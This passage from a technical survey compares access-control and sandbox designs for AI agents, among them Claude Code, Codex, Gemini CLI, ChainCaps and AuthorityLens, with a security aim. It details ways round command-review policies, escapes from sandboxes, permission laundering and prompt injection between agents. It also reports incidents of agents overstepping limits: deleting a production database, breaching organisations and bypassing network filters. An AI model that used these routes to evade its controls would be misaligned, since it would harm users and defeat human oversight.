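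AC4A's evaluation consists of two demonstrations, both using GPT-5.4-mini. One protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game. In the other, an agent books a flight using an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June's events, the agent could see them, but AC4A blocked it from reading July's or adding an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user allowed that particular booking, and it needed a separate permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked in the browser, where AC4A covered a car-rental pop-up but left the flights visible.

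These results show that the mechanism can enforce sensible boundaries on real sites. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, and they did not measure how well the mechanism resists attacks or how it affects task completion. The booking needed at least four separate permissions, which suggests that interruptions could be a serious problem.

### Keeping the mappings up to date

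Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of the mappings AC4A's most significant practical limitation. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's involvement, so users don't have to wait for a site's owner to provide one. But the owner can redesign the page without telling them. AC4A leaves elements visible if they match no entry in the file, since most of a page is headings and menus. The published configuration identifies the calendar grid by the class name "ZlutZ", which looks machine-generated. If Outlook changed that name, the grid would match no entry and the agent would see it without any permission. For programming interfaces, a developer can instead require broad permission for any call that the function doesn't recognise.

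Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, attach rules to the function that a button triggers instead of the button's appearance. Their system, CSAgent, uses a language model to match screen elements with the code that handles them, then traces which functions that code calls. Such rules can still work after a layout change, and developers can revise them when the application changes. In tests on three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, while usefulness fell by 9.33% and delay rose by 6.83%. However, the method needs access to the application's code, which an outsider writing rules for Outlook would not have. The choice of rule also depends on a language model's inference of the user's intent during the run, so CSAgent has a high success rate but offers no guarantee for every run.

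### A denied document and its copy in a log

Suppose all these checks work. A company plans to buy a rival, and a file called memo.docx states the price. The configuration lets an agent read everything on a server except that file. Weeks earlier, a service that converts documents to PDF wrote the memo's full text to convert.log. The agent opens the log to investigate an unrelated failure and reads the price.

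The configuration invariant holds. The pair (read, convert.log) is in C, and the agent never opened memo.docx under any name, so A stays inside C. By contrast, a shell command that read the memo itself would put a forbidden pair into A. The configuration bounds which resources the agent opens, but its author wanted to bound what the agent learns.

Let info(f) be what a reader can learn from file f. Denying the memo keeps its contents from the agent only if

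info(memo) ∩ ⋃ info(f) = ∅, taken over every file f that the agent may read.

Denying an agent the file that contains a price keeps the price from it only if no other file it can read contains a copy. File permissions don't check for copies, and any program that writes a new file can create one without a change to the configuration. Text also spreads through backups, email attachments, search indexes and old versions of documents. A list of permitted files is easier to defend than a list of denied ones, because somebody can read ten permitted files and check them for the price, while denying one file requires being sure that none of the others contains it.

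Information can also leak without any copy. Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that may see this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is marked "weekly", the agent can infer part of next week's schedule. They consider such inferences outside the scope of access control.

### What labels on data add, and what they miss

A label attaches a restriction to data rather than to a file name. If memo.docx is labelled "highly confidential", a rule about everything with that label still applies after someone renames the file, but a rule about memo.docx does not. Labels are more useful when software also applies them to whatever it makes from the labelled data.

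| Where the price appears | Rule on the file's name | Label on the file only | Label that software passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| memo.docx | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same file, renamed | Readable | Blocked | Blocked |
| convert.log | Readable | Readable | Blocked if the converter passes the label on |
| Notes that an employee typed from memory | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since July 2026 files made by Microsoft 365 Copilot inherit the highest label among their sources. In his test with invented data, a report on a fictional acquisition was labelled "highly confidential" without his touching the label menu. This rule is cautious, but it can restrict too much. If one line of a 10,000-line log comes from a restricted memo, an agent barred from the memo also loses access to the other 9,999 lines, unless the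 software labels each line separately.

A label restricts nothing until some component acts on it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "highly confidential" without any Copilot rule that refers to the label. Even with such a rule, titles and citations may appear in Copilot's answers. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) describes a label setting that stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from analysing a file's content, but only in supported versions.

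Sensitive files without a label are harder to exclude. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported in December that Microsoft planned to keep such files out of answers from its Cowork assistant, with release estimated for January 2027. The control relies on an earlier classification of the files, so it will miss whatever the classifier missed. Research systems that label data inside the agent have the same weakness. Sharma and Grossman describe one called FIDES, which attaches confidentiality labels to everything the agent processes. If convert.log arrives without a label, FIDES has no basis for restricting what the agent does with it.

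Correct labels on every file still wouldn't stop an agent from inferring private facts. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes the derivation of private facts from sources that are harmless on their own. For example, a room calendar might show that the finance chief meets outside advisers every Tuesday, and a visitor list might show a rival's lawyers arriving on the same days. An agent that reads both in one session can combine them. Neither record needs a label, so a rule that gives combined data the highest label of its sources would leave the result unlabelled. A company with 1,000 such files has 499,500 pairs that might reveal something together, so it can't realistically review them all beforehand.

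## Shells and code execution: tool rules versus sandboxes

A coding agent usually runs tests, installs packages and searches code through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. A command can be an entire program, so a rule that permits the shell tool by name permits uploading the payroll file as well as running the tests. Even the command's text may not show what will run, because "npm test" runs whatever the project's test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files.

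Let E(t) be every effect that tool t can bring about on its own. An operator who offers the agent a list L of tools allows at least

E(L) = ⋃ E(t), taken over every t in L.

Removing a tool shrinks E(L) only by the effects that no other tool on the list can produce. If the operator removes the file-editing tool but leaves the shell, E(L) stays the same, because the shell can edit files too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that code an agent writes can use the files, credentials and network connections in its environment, so without a sandbox E(shell) contains nearly everything the agent's account on the machine can do.

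### Ten kinds of effect in one session

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list every tool that its software offered in one session and sort the tools into ten broad classes of effect. The agent could see 43 of the 143 tools at the start, and the other 100 appeared only after it ran a search that loads more tool definitions. An auditor who read the list at the start would have seen 30% of the tools, but those tools covered all ten classes.

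For each class, Takashita then removed every tool with that effect except the shell, and worked out whether the agent could still produce it.

| Effect | Tools at the start | Tools loaded later | Still reachable through the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Read secrets in the environment | 1 | 0 | Yes |
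| Change an outside service | 12 | 28 | No |
| Publish something | 1 | 9 | No |
| Reach a person | 7 | 4 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | No |
| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | No |

Removing the named tools blocked the last five effects only because they need a credential that the shell did not have, such as an identity for sending messages. The shell could read secrets in its environment, so if an operator stored a mail token there, the shell could probably send messages too.

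Removing the shell and keeping everything else would have closed only one class, reading secrets, because other tools covered the remaining nine. To stop the agent from writing files, an operator would have to restrict both the shell and the file tools.

The inventory covers one session of one agent, which classified the tools itself from their descriptions. It leaves out any permission checks on individual calls, and its classes are broad. For example, "reach the network" includes both downloading a package and uploading a database. The result shows that a list of tool names can badly misrepresent the tools' effects, but not how often this happens.

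Takashita found a similar weakness in rules about ordinary program code. In a copy of a trading application, Takashita planted eight violations of limits on what parts of the program could do. A check that searched for forbidden names caught two of them, while one that traced which functions could call which others caught all eight, including one call through an alias and one through a helper function. Tracing also missed things on a second application, where it first reported that three entry points could reach a dangerous capability, when the true number was 11. An agent with a shell writes much of its code during the run, so nobody can trace that code beforehand.

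### Counting outcomes and the participants they need

Many coding agents run some commands only after a person or a second model approves them, but a tool inventory does not show this requirement. *AuthorityLens* (September 2026) measures both the effects a configuration can produce and how many participants must cooperate to produce them.

The study begins with 599 outcomes in seven themes, including files, network operations, identity and access, software delivery and data systems. Each outcome specifies a target, the operating conditions and a test for whether it has happened. One example is deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, the project folder where it normally works. An outcome doesn't specify a tool, so a deletion counts the same whether the agent uses a file tool or the shell.

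For each outcome, the paper identifies the smallest group of participants that can bring it about. Participants include the assistant (the agent's main model), the user and any reviewer model. In the paper's bank example, a case handler who can make payments directly can compensate a client alone. If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer must approve it, the bank can still pay, but the smallest group has two members.

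Let X be the set of outcomes that are possible under a configuration, and let m(x) be the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. Then

coverage = |X| / 599

required participation = the average of m(x) over every x in X

A configuration can pass through many states as it runs, and m(x) is the minimum over all of them. If the assistant, acting alone, can delete a file in at least one state, m(x) = 1 for that deletion.

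The researchers read the agents' source code and ran experiments with synthetic data and credentials. Proving an outcome impossible is harder than proving it possible, because it requires ruling out every route instead of completing one successful run. If the researchers missed a route, the agents may be less restricted than they appear, with higher coverage and lower required participation than reported.

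### Three coding agents in 13 configurations

The study covers OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The counts in the third column below are calculated from the study's published scores, as are the averages for Gemini's Plan mode and for Auto-edit with Model Review.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible (of 599) | Possible for the assistant alone | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
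| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.67 |
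| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 1.95 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible, but it removes the need for a second participant. In the other two modes, 279 outcomes require either the user or a reviewer model called the Guardian to take part. Under Full Access, the share of the 599 outcomes that the assistant can reach alone rises from 53% to 100%.

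Coverage alone could therefore mislead someone choosing a mode, because it counts an outcome as possible if the user could approve it, even if no sensible user would. The third column, where the figures are 318 and 599, is more useful for an agent that works overnight with nobody to answer its requests. A reviewer model can also widen the system's reach. The Guardian can bring about 134 of the outcomes independently, so a configuration's author has to consider what the reviewer can do.

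OpenCode's two modes have different names and workflows, but they make the same 537 outcomes possible, none of which needs the user. Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editor but leaves it an unsandboxed shell. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76, or by 86%. That percentage depends on which outcomes the researchers chose, but their choice is unlikely to explain the contrast with OpenCode, since both are Plan modes and only Gemini's removes the shell. Removing the shell can also make an agent less capable, since L3M completed fewer terminal tasks in its restricted set-up without one.

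Of Gemini's other three modes, Default needs the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Model Review adds a reviewer model to almost every route and removes no routes, so coverage stays at 552 while required participation rises by nearly one. Only 11 outcomes finish before the review.

A third measure gives each participant a score. For each outcome, a participant earns 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if its smallest group is a pair, 1/3 for a group of three, and nothing if it cannot help. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. For Codex's assistant in Ask mode, this is

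(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764,

compared with 1.000 under Full Access. The user scores 0.233 in Ask mode and the assistant is still at 0.764, so the scores don't add up to one. They measure what each participant could do, and an assistant that starts a copy of itself keeps its own score while the copy earns the same.

All three measures give every outcome equal weight, regardless of how much harm it could do. They also count a reviewer as a full participant even if it reviews carelessly, which matters if users approve most of what an agent proposes. Gemini's score of 2.84 means that nearly three participants must take part on average, but it doesn't show that any of them would refuse a harmful request. The results apply to specific versions of the three agents and may change with an update.

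### Checking a command and confining it

*AuthorityLens* distinguishes two controls that product settings often mix. Request mediation checks a command before it runs and allows or blocks it. A resource boundary limits what a process can reach while it runs. The most common resource boundary is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or network places on everything a process does, whichever command started it.

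Codex has both a command policy and a sandbox. The policy detects certain dangerous deletions and either rejects them or sends them for review. The researchers found ways for the assistant to carry out the same deletions without the policy detecting them. This let the assistant delete files without review inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits writing. Outside the workspace, the sandbox still blocked the process, so the assistant needed approval.

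OpenCode reviews commands that touch paths outside the project, but the researchers found similar ways around that review. With no sandbox behind the review, the assistant could then delete a file outside the project without the user's approval. The researchers reported these findings privately to both developers on 25 September 2026, and they do not claim that either developer has confirmed them.

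A check on a command's text has to recognise every command that could lead to a deletion, and there is no limit to how many exist. A sandbox can block the deletion without analysing the program, because every program has to go through the operating system to delete a file.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's model to an untrusted user of a computer, its tools to system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system), and the software running the agent to the kernel, the core of the operating system. They examined four agents in the style of OpenClaw, a general assistant that people run on their own machines and extend with other people's add-ons. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the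 message-processing code may then be able to switch off the file check. The operating system's kernel runs with higher privileges than the agent, so the same attack would not be enough to switch off a sandbox that the kernel enforces. The study left out coding agents because their environments are more tightly controlled.

### What Claude Code and Codex cover

Most commercial agents combine several kinds of control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found settings for the agent's scope in 16, approval of individual actions in 15 and written policy rules in 14. The defaults vary widely. The coding agent Aider has no sandbox, whereas Codex can run in a container (an isolated environment) without network access.

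Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that have both permission rules and a sandbox, but their sandboxes cover different operations. In Claude Code, permission rules apply to every tool and are checked before it runs. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic says that the built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the Codex sandbox covers both built-in file operations and the commands that Codex starts, such as Git or a test runner.

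| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| Shell commands | Permission rules, plus the sandbox if it is on | Approval policy and sandbox |
| Built-in file tools | Permission rules only | Sandbox |
| Tools from MCP servers | Permission rules; local servers run with the user's full access | Approval for calls that advertise side effects |
| Where sandboxed commands may write | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders |
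| Network for sandboxed commands | No hosts until the user or a setting allows them | Off |

In Claude Code, a "denyRead" entry in the sandbox settings stops shell commands from reading a file, but the built-in Read tool can still open it. A permission rule that denies reading is a safer way to hide the file, because it applies to the Read tool and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's limits. Similarly, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages.

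According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool call if the tool declares the call destructive. A tool that deletes records without declaring this would not trigger the rule, so this is another case where declared(c) does not cover real(c).

Both products also have permission modes, which decide when the agent must stop and ask for approval. Turning off these prompts does not necessarily remove the sandbox's limits. Codex can run with approval requests disabled and its sandbox intact, so an action that would have needed approval fails. Its full-access mode removes both the requests and the sandbox. In Claude Code's mode that bypasses permission prompts, sandboxed commands may connect to hosts outside the allowed list unless a stricter network setting is on. A user who turned on the sandbox and then turned off the prompts could wrongly believe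 that the network limit still held.

A sandboxed session can also run some commands outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside. The user normally decides, but the retry runs without a prompt in bypass mode or if an existing rule allows the command. A setting turns these retries off. Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, such as Docker, which does not work inside it. If the agent can edit a file that such a command uses, it can change the file and then run the command with the user's full access.

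### File, process and network limits

A sandbox usually limits writing more tightly than reading. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets a command write in only a few folders but read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so users must name each one. OpenAI's newer permission profiles, still in beta, let a user block all files that match a pattern. In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, an agent can write in most of a project but cannot read or change files ending in ".env", which often contain passwords.

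An agent must not be able to write the rules that constrain it, so some files inside the writable folders need extra protection. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings could grant itself more permissions or add a helper program that runs outside the sandbox, so Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files. Codex likewise keeps its own configuration folder read-only.

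Process limits apply to every program that a command starts, so a script can't escape by launching a second script. Programs already running outside the sandbox are a harder problem if they act on requests from inside it. Docker, for example, accepts commands through a local channel called a socket. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to Docker's socket effectively gives it access to the whole machine. The command still lacks permission to write to the rest of the disk itself, but it has the authority to cause those writes because it can have Docker make them. On Linux, Claude Code can block such sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter.

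Claude Code gives a sandboxed command no direct network connection. The command has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each host name against the allowed list. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what the command sends. It also relies on the host name that the command supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts not on the list. Codex keeps commands off the network by default. If a user turns on network access without also turning on OpenAI's network proxy, commands can connect to any host.

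OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a managed network policy for Codex use by the company's own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff must also keep the sandbox on.

### A coarse guarantee

Let S be everything that a sandbox permits. If the sandbox works and no program outside it acts for the command, then for every command s,

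effects(s) ⊆ S.

The configuration's author then only has to check that S ⊆ C, not what each possible command might do. As in the two-tool proof, the guarantee holds whatever the model does. No check on a tool's name or a command's text gives this kind of guarantee for a shell.

The guarantee is coarse because S consists of folders and hosts, while a task needs particular changes to particular files. If a repair requires edits to three files in a 2,000-file project, a sandbox that lets the agent write to the project also lets it overwrite or delete the other 1,997. It also allows the agent to delete a failing test instead of fixing it, since both are writes to a permitted folder.

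File and network limits also interact. A command that can read 100,000 files and connect to one host that accepts uploads can send any of those files there. Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both kinds of limit. Without the network limit, an agent controlled by an attacker could send out the user's private keys, and without the file limit, it could alter the system to gain network access. Anyone who adds a host to the allowed list should therefore reconsider which files commands can read.

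A sandbox has even less control over what happens at the other end of a connection. If it allows connections to GitHub and the coding assistant can read the classic GitHub token, the assistant can list the issues in one repository or merge code in another, since both requests go to the same host. Every pair that the token permits stays in R until somebody narrows the token.

Claude Code can hide a token's value from the agent by giving the sandboxed command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in requests to approved hosts. The command therefore can't leak the token, but it can still use it at the approved host for anything the token permits. Codex's cloud version goes further by making user-configured secrets available during environment setup and removing them before the agent starts work. The same protection contained five classes of effect in Takashita's inventory,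 though there it wasn't deliberate.

A sandbox can also work correctly and still allow too much. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. The database was inside S, so the agent could delete it without the sandbox failing.

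Users can bring the tools outside Claude Code's sandbox under one limit by running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The boundary then covers file tools, local MCP servers and helper programs. However, the agent can still access the contents of the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can send out anything stored there, including Codex's own credentials.

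In two incidents in 2026, agents got past limits their developers believed would isolate them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI reported in September that an agent in a training run had bypassed network filtering and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

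The inclusion effects(s) ⊆ S holds for the sandbox that is running, which may differ from the one in the settings file. Codex has a command for testing its sandbox by running any other command inside it. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a few test commands, because commands that users type into the program usually run outside the sandbox. Such a test can reveal that the sandbox never started. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing, but a separate setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

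## Tools that add tools, agents or later sessions

The inductive proof assumes that the tools and credentials stay the same and that one agent makes every call. But many agents can make calls that load a new tool, obtain a token, hand work to another agent, save notes for the next session or schedule a later run. If the configuration permits these calls, the enforcement point admits them, and the next step of the proof may then rely on an assumption that is no longer true.

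| Call | Step of the proof it threatens | Rule that restores the step |
|---|---|---|
| Load a new tool | real(c) ⊆ declared(c), because nobody has checked the new tool's declaration | The enforcement point refuses any tool whose definition nobody has approved |
| Receive a credential | The same inclusion, because existing tools may now do more than they declare | The credential's scope lies inside C, and the model never holds the credential |
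| Delegate to another agent | The update of A, which omits the other agent's calls | The other agent's calls pass an enforcement point, with an allowance inside the delegator's |
| Write to memory | The check that declared(c) ⊆ C, if it later accepts stored text as proof of permission | Stored text never grants permission |
| Schedule a later run | The same check, if it uses an allowance that has since shrunk | The enforcement point uses the allowance in force when the run takes place |

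### Tools that appear during a run

An agent's software requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which can change that list during a session and notify the software. A server that offers tools for listing and reading invoices on Monday can add a tool on Tuesday for deleting them. If the configuration permits the server as a whole, deletion joins R without review. If the configuration's author meant to permit only the two original tools, deletion is excess reach.

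Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that engineers used to review a service before connecting it, whereas users can now connect MCP servers themselves. The public MCP registry offers little protection, since a publisher only has to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain, and nobody has to review the code. A publisher can also change a server after people have come to trust it. Errico and colleagues, who all work for vendors in this market, cite an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers, whom its declaration did not list as recipients.

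A pinned manifest is a record of reviewed tool definitions. The agent's software compares the server's current list with the record and rejects anything that differs. The software can also pin the server's code by storing a fingerprint of the package. With open discovery, the software accepts whatever tools the server currently offers.

| What the publisher changes | Open discovery | Pinned definitions | Pinned definitions and package |
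|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool for deleting invoices | Available at once | Refused until reviewed | Refused until reviewed |
| Rewrites a tool's description | The model reads the new text | Refused until reviewed | Refused until reviewed |
| Releases new code for a server on the user's machine, with the same definitions | New code runs after an update | New code runs after an update | Old code keeps running |
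| Changes a remote service, with the same definitions | New behaviour | New behaviour | New behaviour |

Pinning keeps the old code running even when a new version fixes a flaw. A company that had pinned an early version of the MCP file server would have kept the symbolic-link error until somebody approved the repaired version. Pinning also can't detect a change inside a remote service, so the operator has to trust whoever runs it or limit what its credential permits.

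Errico and colleagues recommend private registries, which list only servers the organisation has approved, and gateways that check calls at a single point. An agent can still search for unfamiliar tools, provided it can't call one before it has been reviewed. Takashita notes that run-time discovery leaves the set of tools open-ended but does not change the check that the deployment needs. Somebody still has to keep the list of permitted effects complete, and it is unclear who would do this when discovery is open.

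### What a delegate receives

An agent often splits a task and gives parts of it to other agents. The usual safety rule, which L3M applies to requests for child agents, is attenuation: a delegate receives no more than its delegator holds. If a planning agent can read and write one repository and gives a testing agent permission to read it, the testing agent can pass on permission to read but not to write. Repeating the rule keeps every delegate's allowance inside C₀, the allowance of the agent at the top. Their combined access therefore stays inside it too, however many delegates there are:

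A₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ⊆ C₀

Software outside the model has to narrow the scope of permissions at each delegation. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, observes that OAuth's token exchange, a standard way to swap one token for another, can record who acted for whom but does not compute a narrower scope at each step. A log could correctly show that the user delegated to the planner and the planner to the tester, while the tester's token still permits everything the user can do.

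Attenuation also does not prevent misunderstandings. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that each agent in a long chain may pass on any instruction that looks acceptable without questioning it. A small error about what the user wanted can then reach the last agent, which may do the wrong thing without exceeding its permissions.

### A budget that travels with the data

Even a single agent can combine permitted calls into something its user never meant to allow, as the payroll agent could by reading salaries and then posting them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this "permission laundering" and apply attenuation to the data itself. Each piece of data carries a budget, the set of outlets it may still reach, such as a screen, a folder or an email address. A manifest written by the operator sets the initial budget for each source. When tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into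 output y, the budget of y is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Pass(t) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have, whatever its inputs. Suppose the finance chief's agent has fetched a public pay survey and now uses three tools to read the salary spreadsheet, summarise both documents and email the summary to a distribution list. The possible outlets are displaying to the finance chief, saving to a team folder and sending by email.

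| Step | Data | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chain | Public pay survey | {display, save, email} |
| read_file | Salary spreadsheet | {display, save} |
| summarize, with Pass = {display, email} | Summary of both | {display, email} ∩ {display, save} ∩ {display, save, email} = {display} |
| send_email | The summary, as an argument | Needs "email", so ChainCaps refuses the call |

The agent can show the finance chief the summary but can't email it. Adding more tools to the chain would not let it send the email, because an intersection contains only what all its parts share. Jiang and colleagues prove that if ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, the initial budget of every contributing source includes the outlet the call uses. An exception requires a signed token that works once, for one request and one set of sources.

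A model can also write a tool argument based on what it has read without copying any identifiable input. ChainCaps therefore applies a single budget to whatever the model writes. This budget is the intersection of the budgets of everything in the context. It also blocks harmless output, as does limiting an answer to readers who may see everything the agent has read. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced wrongful refusals on a set of difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%, but a reset is safe only if the software also discards the model's context.

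Budgets can express rules that a scale from "public" to "secret" cannot. Ten independent kinds of outlet give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of permitted outlets. A system with one label per value would need 1,024 labels to distinguish them, while a budget needs 10 yes-or-no entries.

Jiang and colleagues built ChainCaps as a proxy between agents and MCP servers and tested it on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, three times each on five models. The proxy reduced the attack success rate from between 25.2% and 67.8%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the models still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. The attacks that still succeeded mostly involved injected instructions, shell commands and scripts that the agent wrote for later execution. A proxy that monitors only tool calls can't track data through a shell.

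The results also depend heavily on how the manifests are written. In a separate test, expert manifests blocked every attack, manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9%, and naive ones blocked 27.3% and let only half the legitimate tasks finish. These percentages are rough, since they would fit a test with as few as 11 attacks, but the gap between expert and naive manifests is large. The proxy refuses calls to outlets that the manifest does not cover. It identifies these outlets by keywords in tool names and descriptions, a method that found every outlet in one collection of tools but also flagged many harmless tools.

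The theorem covers only data movements the proxy can observe, and it assumes the manifests are correct. If a malicious server declares an overly permissive Pass for its own tool and the operator accepts it, ChainCaps enforces the wrong budget.

### Sequences that no agent may complete

Muruaga limits combinations of actions instead of tracking each piece of data. An agent's scope lists the resources, action types and classes of data it may use, and the pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When the agent delegates, the software keeps only the items permitted both to the agent and to the delegate's role, and applies the prohibitions from both, so delegation cannot add permissions or remove prohibitions.

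Suppose one prohibited pair is reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. Once an agent has read confidential data, the enforcement point refuses any outside message for the rest of the session. It keeps one history for the whole session, so the rule still applies if one delegate reads the data and another tries to send the message. Some attacks need a longer sequence, such as reading a document, writing a copy and then sending the copy to a colleague. Each pair in that sequence might be acceptable, so an operator can also prohibit the three actions in that order.

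The session also has numerical limits, for example on irreversible actions, cost and depth of delegation. If it allows two bank transfers and the planner has made one, a delegate can make at most one more. Muruaga proves that a delegate can never affect more resources than its delegator could, though it may affect just as many. The theorem applies only between a delegate and the agents above it, so two delegates working side by side could each inherit the one remaining transfer and make two in total, unless they share a counter.

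Another theorem shows that no permitted sequence can produce a prohibited outcome if the list contains, for each prohibited outcome, at least one pair of actions needed to produce it, and the enforcement point admits calls one at a time. If calls were admitted simultaneously, one delegate could ask to read while another asked to send, and both requests could be checked against an empty history. A user can exempt a pair by declaring a task that needs both actions, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer, but an attacker may be able to use the same exemption.

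Muruaga tested the design on two public sets of injection attacks. On InjecAgent, software checked whether the rules would refuse the attacker's call, without running a model. On AgentDojo, the test inserted the attacker's call after Claude Haiku 4.5's first legitimate call, so the model's own resistance made no difference.

| Test | Kind of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
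|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 cases | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, 510 cases | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, four domains | Sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the direct-harm attacks succeeded because each needed only one permitted action with a bad argument, such as a transfer to the wrong account. The rules check the type of action and leave the arguments to other controls. The 0% figures show that the mechanism enforces its list, but they don't show that a company's list would be complete, since Muruaga wrote a separate list for each benchmark. Removing one pair from the InjecAgent list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

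The rules also blocked useful work. On 949 AgentDojo combinations of a task and an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval. The full evaluation covers 3,154 instances, but some overlap, and none comes from a real deployment.

### Agents with separate allowances

Attenuation bounds what a group of delegates can do because a single allowance limits all of them. But most companies will also run agents that different people set up for different purposes. Suppose a payroll agent may read salaries and write to a shared folder, while a newsletter agent may read that folder and email people outside the company. If the payroll agent saves a salary table in the folder, the newsletter agent can send it to thousands of subscribers.

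Each agent stayed inside its own allowance. Their combined access lies inside C₁ ∪ C₂, but nobody approved that union for a single task. Muruaga's rule against reading and then sending doesn't apply if the agents work in separate sessions. ChainCaps could stop the email only if it kept the file's budget when the newsletter agent opened the file. Messages between agents create the same problem, and they can carry instructions as well as data. An attacker who controls the payroll agent could leave a note in the folder that leads the newsletter agent to send whatever the attacker wants.

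*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a check for such combinations before deployment. The check draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads. Two agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because even a reply to a request may contain an injected instruction. An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it, or any agent it can reach along the arrows, is allowed to do. For the payroll agent, this includes emailing outsiders.

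To judge how serious a link is, Parisel places the company's resources in a tree of departments and defines the distance between two actions as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In the worked example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, so the distance between two sensitive actions in those departments is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. If the smallest unit containing both resources is the whole company, at depth 0, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. The company chooses a threshold and ignores links whose most distant pair of actions falls below it.

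In the seven-step procedure, the security team first builds the tree and labels sensitive resources. It then records which approvals unlock which resources, which domains must stay apart and which agents may influence one another. Next, it sets the limits, computes the links, draws the graph and checks it. The graph passes if no agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance, the company has approved every arrow, and no connected agents form a prohibited combination. Whenever permissions change, the team recomputes the links, redraws the graph and checks it again.

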